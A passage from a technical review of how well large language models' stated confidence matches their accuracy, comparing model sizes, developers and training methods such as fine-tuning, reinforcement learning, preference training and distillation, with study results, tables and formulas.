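All of these methods need the model's weights or activations, which most widely used services do not provide, according to Merdjanovska and colleagues. Each of Luo and colleagues' training runs also took about 60 hours on four data-centre processors, even for a small model. Developers can do this work, but a company that rents a closed model usually cannot and has to correct the stated number from outside, whether or not the developer has already tried to improve it.

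## Are larger models' confidence statements more reliable?

Larger models are usually better calibrated than smaller ones when all of them answer the same questions, mainly because they get more of the answers right. Size is therefore a poor guide to calibration once the questions change. This matters to an overseer who has to correct stated confidence from outside, who would save a lot of labelling if models of similar size misstated it by similar amounts.

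### Eighty models on one test

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to law. The prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. The study took three confidence scores from each reply: the stated number, the average token probability, and a score for hedging words such as "probably". A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, assigned the hedging score after a program removed the stated number from the reply.

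Alibaba's Qwen3 family offers the cleanest comparison of sizes, because its developer trained the models in similar ways. They can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. These are the results for stated confidence:

| Parameters | Direct: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Reasoning: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.526 | 41.5% | 0.556 | 0.519 |
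| 1.7 billion | 39.9% | 0.499 | 0.584 | 69.5% | 0.249 | 0.686 |
| 4 billion | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.691 | 76.6% | 0.165 | 0.783 |
| 8 billion | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.712 | 84.0% | 0.073 | 0.764 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.704 | 82.9% | 0.096 | 0.750 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.689 | 84.1% | 0.099 | 0.733 |

When the models answered directly, ECE fell with each increase in size. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was close to chance for the smallest model, peaked at 8 billion parameters and then fell slightly. When the models reasoned first, ECE also stopped improving at 8 billion parameters, where accuracy levelled off. An overseer who moves from the 8-billion to the 32-billion-parameter model in this family should not expect its confidence to be a better guide to which answers are wrong.

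Reasoning lowered ECE at every size. Tao and colleagues argue that this doesn't require higher accuracy, citing Qwen3-235B, which they say was 67% accurate with reasoning. But their full results list 88.0% for that model, and reasoning raised the accuracy of every model in the table by at least 14 percentage points. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored almost the same on all three measures as the 32-billion-parameter model without it. The analysis excluded replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which happened mainly to reasoning models, so reasoning may look slightly better here than it is.

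The study includes six Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and write replies that people prefer. Post-training lowered the ECE of stated confidence in all six, by 0.03 to 0.07. It raised the ECE of token probability in all six, by 0.02 to 0.10, although the paper's text reports an improvement for every kind of score. The results for token probability fit the older finding that training on human preferences can make these probabilities less well calibrated.

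Quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, made little difference. It changed the ECE of stated confidence by less than 0.03 in every Qwen3 comparison, and the small models were slightly better calibrated after quantization. The subject of the question mattered more. The hedging score's average AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

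Hedging language had the best average calibration and discrimination of the three scores, but its discrimination fell as model size increased, from an AUROC of 0.763 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.705 for the one with 32 billion parameters. Tao and colleagues attribute this to small models' trouble following instructions. Llama 4 Maverick gave low scores to badly formed replies, many of which were also wrong. Maverick also saw the question and the explanation, so it may have detected some errors itself. The smallest model's higher AUROC therefore doesn't mean that small models are better at detecting their own mistakes.

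On average, the analysis dropped 17% of replies because a program could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. For the smallest Qwen3 model, it dropped up to 5,000. An overseer would have to deal with those replies, so the gap between small and large models is wider in practice than the table shows.

### Why calibration improves with size

Shen's results for eleven models clearly indicate that small models are more overconfident than large ones because they are wrong more often, not because they state higher confidence. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, and it hardly changed with size. Accuracy rose towards that level as the models got larger, closing the gap between confidence and accuracy.

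The Qwen2.5 models show this best because they cover the widest range of sizes. Since ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, a model's mean confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE. It equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin, which is probably nearly true of the smaller models.

| Parameters | ARC: accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
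|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 83% | 22.4% | 0.631 | 86% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 88% | 42.9% | 0.412 | 84% |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 98% | 59.0% | 0.389 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 92% | 69.2% | 0.211 | 90% |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 94% | 78.5% | 0.129 | 91% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on ARC rose by 58 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 47. The smallest model's stated confidence cannot have averaged more than 83%, so it was not unusually high. The model gave confident answers about as often as the others did, but it was wrong two times out of three.

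The 3-billion-parameter model is an exception to the trend that supports this explanation. It got more ARC questions right than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its ECE was slightly higher because it stated higher confidence. Calibration improves with size only if stated confidence stays roughly constant.

The result is similar for the Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested. For direct answers, accuracy plus ECE is between 0.90 and 0.93 at all six sizes, while accuracy ranges from 25% to 70%. These models are from a different generation and took a harder test, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to Shen's questions. However, both studies used multiple-choice questions, and Shen's largest model had 14 billion parameters.

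### What happens when the questions change

If stated confidence hardly varies, a model's calibration gap depends almost entirely on its accuracy on the task. Size predicts the gap only because it predicts accuracy, and task difficulty affects accuracy just as strongly. Qwen2.5-7B is almost five times larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it did about as well on TruthfulQA's harder questions (69.2% accuracy, ECE 0.211) as the smaller model did on ARC (66.5% accuracy, ECE 0.210).

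Suppose an overseer measures the gap for a size class on one task and subtracts it from the stated confidence on another. Let the mean stated confidence be the same on both tasks. The gap that remains after the correction is then

$$\bigl[\overline{\text{conf}} - (\overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc}_{\text{old}})\bigr] - \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - \text{acc}_{\text{new}}$$

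The stated confidence cancels out, so the remaining error is the difference in accuracy between the two tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, a correction based on ARC would leave confidence on TruthfulQA about 19 points too high, and one based on TruthfulQA would leave confidence on ARC about 19 points too low.

Shen's fitted temperatures differ in the same way. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first turns a stated 90% into 91%, and the second turns it into 56%. No single temperature could serve both tasks even for this one model, so none could serve 7-billion-parameter models in general.

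Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that an easy enough task can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. They registered their main analyses in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results afterwards, and tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Across all of them, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The average hides large differences between tasks, as five of the models show:

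| Model | Law-school logic puzzles: stated / right | School reading test: stated / right | Science questions: stated / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 67% / 29% | 68% / 88% | 84% / 94% |
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 79% / 93% | 92% / 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% / 34% | 86% / 84% | 95% / 91% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90% / 38% | 86% / 92% | 95% / 95% |
| OpenAI o3 | 82% / 97% | 76% / 98% | 83% / 98% |

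Claude Haiku 3 was Anthropic's smallest model of its generation, so an overseer might lower its stated confidence on every task. That would help on the logic puzzles, where the model was 38 points overconfident, but hurt on the reading test, where it was 21 points underconfident. Difficulty also depends on the model. The puzzles were hard for GPT-4o but easy for o3, a reasoning model, and o3 was underconfident on them. Michael and colleagues had only 86 puzzles left after removing any that one of the models had failed to answer properly, but chance can't explain gaps this large.

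For the two Llama models, ECE varied more with the task than with model size. The larger model had a lower ECE on five of the six question sets and a higher one on the sixth, but the two models never differed by more than about 0.06. The smaller model's ECE was 0.05 on the science set and 0.57 on the puzzles.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known it in people since the 1970s. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The sets in the table also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues wrote a sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then asks it to guess the age at death and state how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

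US government life tables give the correct probability for any guess. If a person of sex s has reached age a, and the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, that probability is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here S_i is the chance that a person who has reached age a survives to age i, and q_i is the chance that a person aged i dies at that age. A wider margin adds terms to the sum, which makes the question easier without changing anything else.

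With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a line to each model's overconfidence as the questions got harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a slope near 1 means that confidence barely changes with difficulty. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, 0.94 for the smaller Llama model and 0.87 for the larger one. The average was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. Reasoning therefore seems to affect the slope more than size does, at least between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

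Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. An automated check found strong signs of memorized figures from the life tables in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found such signs in only one of 751 replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose slope was 0.18, so memory cannot be the whole explanation. The hard-easy effect also remained among replies with no sign of memorized figures.

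### Where larger models were no better calibrated

Some studies find no benefit from size. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that read images, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about X-rays and other scans. It compared each model with the next size up in its family. Calibration improved in 8 of 15 comparisons and worsened in 7, and the average error rose slightly. The comparisons cover only five steps in size, each counted on three groupings of the questions, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent comparisons would be.

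These figures measure confidence by the share of 20 sampled replies that agree, not by stated confidence. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy rose from 56% to 65% between 2 and 32 billion parameters, while agreement rose from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, accuracy rose by 4 points and agreement by 11, so the larger model was more overconfident. InternVL3-38B was less accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version. Byun and colleagues' results therefore fit the account above, that size improves calibration when accuracy catches up with confidence, which it mostly did not do in these families.

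Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a case where the most expensive model was the worst calibrated. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course collected 50 replies per question from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1: nano, mini and the full model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, agreement among replies had an expected calibration error of 0.36 for nano, 0.30 for mini and 0.41 for the full model. The full model was no more accurate than mini (48% against 52%), but its replies agreed with one another more often. When at least 80% of the full model's replies agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

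The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a fixed prompt, and got an ECE of 0.41 for the full model and 0.34 for mini. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance. A smaller check on three Claude models gave a similar result. Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement and an ECE of 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

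The same OpenAI models show a milder result for stated confidence. On MMLU-Pro, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 nano was clearly the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.243, while mini (0.168) and the full model (0.176) were about equal. Ding's finding is a good reason not to trust agreement more when it comes from a top model, but it doesn't show that top models misstate their confidence more than cheaper ones do.

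### Equal accuracy, different calibration

Even if size matters mainly through accuracy, an overseer can't correct a model's stated confidence using accuracy alone, because equally accurate models can state different levels of confidence. On MMLU-Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered between 77% and 79% of the questions correctly, but their ECEs were 0.081, 0.119 and 0.177.

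Recent models differ even more on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its leaderboard reports accuracy together with a calibration error based on stated confidence:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

This squares the gap in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. In November 2026, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard listed one model with an accuracy of 46.50% and a calibration error of 20 points, directly above another with 46.44% and 51 points. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the second as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro with a similar accuracy of 44.32% and a calibration error of 38.

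The average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot be larger than this calibration error. The model with an error of 20 therefore had an average stated confidence of at most about 67%. The limit for Gemini is 97%, and its error of 51 would be hard to reach without stating near-certainty on many wrong answers. Dai and Wang found that Gemini tended to state exactly 100 on easier questions, and the same tendency could explain the error here.

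Higher accuracy did not guarantee a lower calibration error. One model on the leaderboard was right on only 20.3% of the questions but had a calibration error of 34, well below Gemini's. The test exaggerates overconfidence because Scale Labs accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had answered incorrectly. The size of these errors is therefore a poor guide to calibration on everyday questions, but every model took the same test, so the differences between them are still informative.

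### Price tiers and parameter counts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so an overseer who wants to adjust for model size has to rely on product tier and price. A tier ranks only the models that one developer sells at one time, so it does not show how a "mini" from one company compares with a "Flash" from another. Its meaning also changes with each generation. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku are in the same tier, but Tao and colleagues found that ECE fell from 0.498 to 0.297 between them, while accuracy rose from 42% to 60%.

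A published parameter count can also be ambiguous, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time, so a rule based on size could place it in either of two classes. For direct answers, its ECE was 0.264, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter model's and much lower than the 0.370 of the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy, 66%, was also much closer to the 14-billion-parameter model's than to the 4-billion-parameter model's.

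An overseer can estimate the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy without knowing the model's size. Mean stated confidence can be calculated from the replies without labels. Marking 100 answers from the actual task gives accuracy to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal GPT-4o's 50-point gap on the logic puzzles but not a five-point gap.

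## Do a model's developer and training history predict how it misstates confidence?

A model's developer is a poor predictor of how the model misstates confidence. Training history is a somewhat better one, because researchers can partly explain how each stage of training affects stated confidence. But it is a more reliable guide to whether a model will overstate or understate its confidence than to how much, and developers of closed models seldom publish enough of that history for an overseer to use.

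### Models from the same developer

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models from three developers on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions were physical puzzles and exact calculations. The other half asked for single words from well-known books, or for facts that a model had almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times.

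| Developer | Models | Brier score, best to worst | ECE, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 at three reasoning settings, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano | 0.117 to 0.141 | 0.067 to 0.091 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.103 to 0.251 | 0.069 to 0.169 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Flash-Lite | 0.103 to 0.367 | 0.086 to 0.344 |

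Google's 3.1 generation included both Pro Preview, which tied for the most reliable stated confidence in the study, and Flash-Lite, which had the least reliable. Flash-Lite nearly always stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence, and it was right 55% of the time. An overseer who trusted Flash-Lite's confidence because of Pro Preview's record would have been misled.

The developer accounts for about 31% of the variation in Brier score across the 15 models, but sorting the same models into three groups at random would account for about 14% on average. Much of the variation among each developer's models follows size and release date. Within a generation, the larger model usually had the better score, although GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting did worse than Mini and Nano. Claude Sonnet improved from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145 over three releases, and Claude Opus from 0.191 to 0.149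 to 0.103. Flash-Lite, however, did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models despite being newer.

OpenAI's narrow range looks more like a family trait, but three of its five entries are the same model with different reasoning settings. Mini and Nano also gave no usable answer to 12% and 19% of the questions, mostly because they declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books, and this removed many questions on which they could have been confidently wrong. The direction of the error also varied. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so a correction that lowers stated confidence would help with Flash-Lite but worsen Opus's underconfidence.

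A developer's models can also change character from one generation to the next. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reported how four OpenAI reasoning models did on *Humanity's Last Exam* and on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: stated / right | GSM8K: stated / right |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93% / 8% | 100% / 96% |
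| o3-mini | 96% / 13% | 100% / 96% |
| o4-mini | 77% / 18% | 99% / 97% |
| o3 | 55% / 20% | 84% / 97% |

A correction based on o1's results on the exam would subtract 85 points and take o3's average confidence below zero. But o3's lower figures were not much more informative. They were spread almost evenly between 0 and 100, and their calibration error of 34 points was hardly better than the 36 points expected from random numbers. On the easy problems, o3 was underconfident, while o4-mini, from the same generation, was nearly calibrated. When Han and colleagues also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, it gave no explanation, but its average on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90%. These models are now old, and the results matter here only as a record of how much one developer's models changed in a few months.

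### The same model on different tasks

If each model at least misstated its confidence in its own consistent way, an overseer could measure that once and use the result everywhere. Two studies from September and October 2026, which had three models in common, give little evidence of such consistency.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, and state their confidence in each match. The youngest writer had given the most formal answer, and most of the models tended to assign it to an adult. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six developers three times on each of 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, and gave most of the models a separate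 quiz on reading charts. The figures below for the document questions come from the easier version, in which the folder held only the relevant files.

| Model | Matching writers: stated / right | Reading charts: stated / right | Searching documents: stated / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% / 94% | 89% / 97% | 92% / 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% / 76% | 98% / 84% | 100% / 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% / 63% | 98% / 97% | 99% / 83% |

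GPT-5.6 Sol was close to calibrated on the first two tasks and about 16 points overconfident on the third. An overseer who measured that gap on the documents and subtracted it from the model's stated confidence on the matching task would have made accurate figures about 15 points too low. Claude Fable 5 went from 27 points underconfident to slightly overconfident. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro erred in the same direction by a similar amount each time, between 10 and 15 points. This is some evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a stable bias, but the results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues show that it would be unsafe to assume the same of other Google models.

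Both studies are small, and Lee's, presented as a case study, used only three texts. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their wording. A more lenient check changed 46 of about 1,470 verdicts from wrong to right, so the true overconfidence on the documents may be a few points lower. Neither problem is large enough to explain the difference between 1 and 16 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

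In Lee's data, the choice of model accounts for about 60% of the variation in stated confidence. Within a single model, correctness accounts for less than 8%. Confidence was slightly higher on right answers for Claude Fable 5, had no measurable relation to correctness for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and was higher on wrong answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. The test used only three texts, so one misleading passage could produce a negative relation, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's results on this task show that a model's average confidence can be almost exactly right even when its individual numbers do not help to find the errors.

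### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

The developer's name covers many different training procedures, so it may be more useful to look at the procedures themselves. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain why this tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. The training program minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which equals a measure of distance between the model's distribution π and that of the data, plus a constant:

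$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x)\bigr] = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi\bigr) + \text{const}$$

Suppose that questions of a certain kind have the answer "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, and that the model cannot tell the two cases apart. If it gives A the probability p, its average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1-p)$$

This is lowest at p = 0.6, so the loss pushes the model towards the true frequency.

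The argument does not extend to stated confidence. When a pretrained model writes "90% sure", it is producing a plausible continuation of the text, and the loss does not depend on whether the preceding answer was right. Consistent with this, Tao and colleagues found that the stated confidence of pretrained Qwen3 models was worse calibrated than that of the post-trained versions.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen examples, so its effect on stated confidence should depend on how confidence is expressed in those examples. A model trained only on confident answers learns to write confident answers, but it can learn to state its actual success rate if the confidence levels in the examples match that rate.

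Xie and colleagues tested fine-tuning against two methods based on rewards, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the same training questions for each. They measured confidence from token probabilities: the probability of the chosen label in classification tasks, and elsewhere the probability of "Yes" when the program asked whether the answer was correct. The averages over seven question sets were:

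| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Fine-tuning clearly did best, and it made a practical difference in a test where the model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%.

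The training data included examples in which the model judged its own answers, and the test used the same seven kinds of task as the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on written answers doesn't include such examples, so an overseer should not expect it to improve calibration this much.

### Why rewards push probabilities towards certainty

Reinforcement learning replaces the text-prediction loss with a reward. The table's second method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. In the example with answers A and B, a reward of 1 for a right answer gives an expected reward of

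$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time, even though A is wrong in 40% of cases. Xie and colleagues argue more generally that any small advantage shifts more and more probability to one answer, so the model's probabilities end up reflecting what earns reward rather than how often the answer is right.

The experiment by Xie and colleagues supports only part of the theory. GRPO and preference training both lowered ECE, which they attribute to higher accuracy, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. The model had already been through reinforcement learning before its release, so the experiment shows that further reinforcement learning did not remove an existing problem, but not how that problem arose.

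Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method in the last row, trains on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the other reply, π_ref is the model before this training, and β is a constant. The loss keeps falling as the probability of y_w grows relative to that of y_l, and no term stops this growth where the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

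Preference training can also affect the stated number through the people who rate the replies. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confident-sounding replies tend to get higher ratings whether or not they are right. Training on such ratings rewards a model for sounding sure. The paper's experiment imitates this by rewarding words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Tao and colleagues' comparison points the other way, but it covers post-training as a whole. None of the studies here isolates the effect of human preferences on a stated percentage, so the common claim that preference training makes stated confidence worse is plausible but unproved.

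### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers train reasoning models with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. If the reward depends only on the answer, it gives no direct signal about the confidence written after it, so one would expect the model to keep stating confidence as it did before. Consistent with this, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was heavily skewed towards high values after GRPO. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO gave 3% higher accuracy than fine-tuning on average but left confidence clustered near 1, almost exactly as it had been before training.

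Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found a more favourable result for stated confidence. They compared models that share a base but differ in later training. One set starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The first model is Alibaba's ordinary chat version. The second is a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by its own R1 model, and the third, Skywork-OR1, adds reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's version. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC:

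| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate science | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 9.7%, 0.752, 0.695 | 39.4%, 0.411, 0.603 | 5.3%, 0.623, 0.615 |
| Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | 65.7%, 0.240, 0.813 | 62.6%, 0.217, 0.798 | 7.3%, 0.702, 0.611 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 51.3%, 0.183, 0.928 | 63.6%, 0.174, 0.790 | 6.8%, 0.624, 0.615 |

Between the first two rows, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell in both mathematics and science. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from higher accuracy, as it did with model size. In mathematics, the third model was less accurate than the second but had a lower ECE. Its mean stated confidence cannot have been above 70%, whereas the second model's was probably close to 90%. Reinforcement learning seems to have lowered stated confidence here, although the reward was for solving problems.

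The rise in AUROC matters more to an overseer, because no correction curve could have produced it. In mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.928. The test had only 60 problems, each attempted five times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 14-billion-parameter models showed the same order. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with discrimination worsening during GRPO training as accuracy rose. Zeng and colleagues' comparison cannot resolve this disagreement, because they compared finished models from different organizations, which differ in more than whether they were trained with reinforcement learning.

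On factual questions, reasoning training did not improve AUROC, and it made ECE worse after fine-tuning. The models also declined far fewer questions. Across two sets of factual questions, the 32-billion-parameter chat model left 2,492 unanswered, compared with 76 for the fine-tuned version and 63 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. ECE was calculated only on attempted questions, so the reasoning models were scored on many that the chat model had left unanswered. This explains part of the apparent loss of calibration. The change still matters to an overseer, because questions that used to get "I don't know" now get an answer with high stated confidence.

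### Distillation

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher). For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's reasoning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a version in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The extra information makes the teacher's guidance useful, but it also makes the teacher's stated confidence too high for the student. Suppose the student solves a question in 40% of attempts, and the same model solves it in 98% of attempts when it can see the solution. A stated confidence of 98% is correct for the teacher, but the student learns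 to state the same number without seeing the solution and is 58 points overconfident.

Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula. Let μ(X) be the student's chance of solving question X, and μ_T(X, Z) the chance when the model also sees the information Z. If that information helps on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\bigr] > 0$$

and a student that copies the teacher's confidence aims at a target that is too high. No rule based on the question alone can recover the teacher's number exactly, because it depends on something the student never sees.

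In these tests, Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all stated close to 100% confidence after this kind of distillation. Larger models were more accurate, but their stated confidence was not visibly different. Distillation could also make confidence much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On a test of choosing and calling software tools, the 8-billion-parameter model originally gave the right answer strictly higher confidence in 40% of pairs of right and wrong answers. After distillation, that fell to 9%, mainly because the model gave almost every answer the same confidence.

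Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that distillation worsens overconfidence. Distillation raised mean confidence in all eight combinations of model, task and method they report, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two shrank in every case. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, confidence rose from 90% to 97% while the gap fell from 59 points to 48.

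Their remedy replaces the confidence figures in the training data and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. A program has the student attempt each question several times and calculates the share of attempts that succeed. It then replaces the confidence figure with that share, both in the student's answer and in the information shown to the teacher. Eight attempts per question were enough in their tests. On the software-tool task, the remedy cut the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.321 to 0.228 and raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 9% to 56%. Accuracy was also three points higher.

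The average gap on that task fell from 32 points to almost zero, but the remaining ECE of 0.228 means sizeable errors at different confidence levels were cancelling each other out.

### Training for calibration

Developers can also reward calibration directly. A common reward, with z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for stated confidence, is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer, so a model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

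In practice the model first has to try such numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three small open models from different developers before any calibration training. In each, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers had high numbers too. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model only through the replies it happens to produce. If the model states the value c_i with probability π_i, and u_i is the expected reward for doing so, the push on that value's score η_i is

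$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i \,(u_i - J)$$

where J is the average reward. A number that the model states once in a thousand replies therefore gets a very weak push, however well it would suit a hard question.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward above, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model shifted probability among a few high confidence values it already used until its average confidence about matched its accuracy. Its success rate dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%. An overseer could have achieved much the same result by applying a correction curve to the model's stated confidence.

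They propose a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. A program samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.70 and its wrong ones 0.20. Training draws equally on all target values, so low ones are no longer rare. Adding this step improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods, with comparable accuracy.

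Calibration rewards can also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got 65.8% of science questions right after training with the combined reward, compared with 74.5% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. The combined reward gave only a slightly lower ECE, at 0.143 instead of 0.169.

Such training can carry over to new topics. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated predictions had almost no relation to their actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. The trained predictions came from a small added component that reads the model's internal activations,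 not from a number the model wrote, so some of the improvement may be due to that change.

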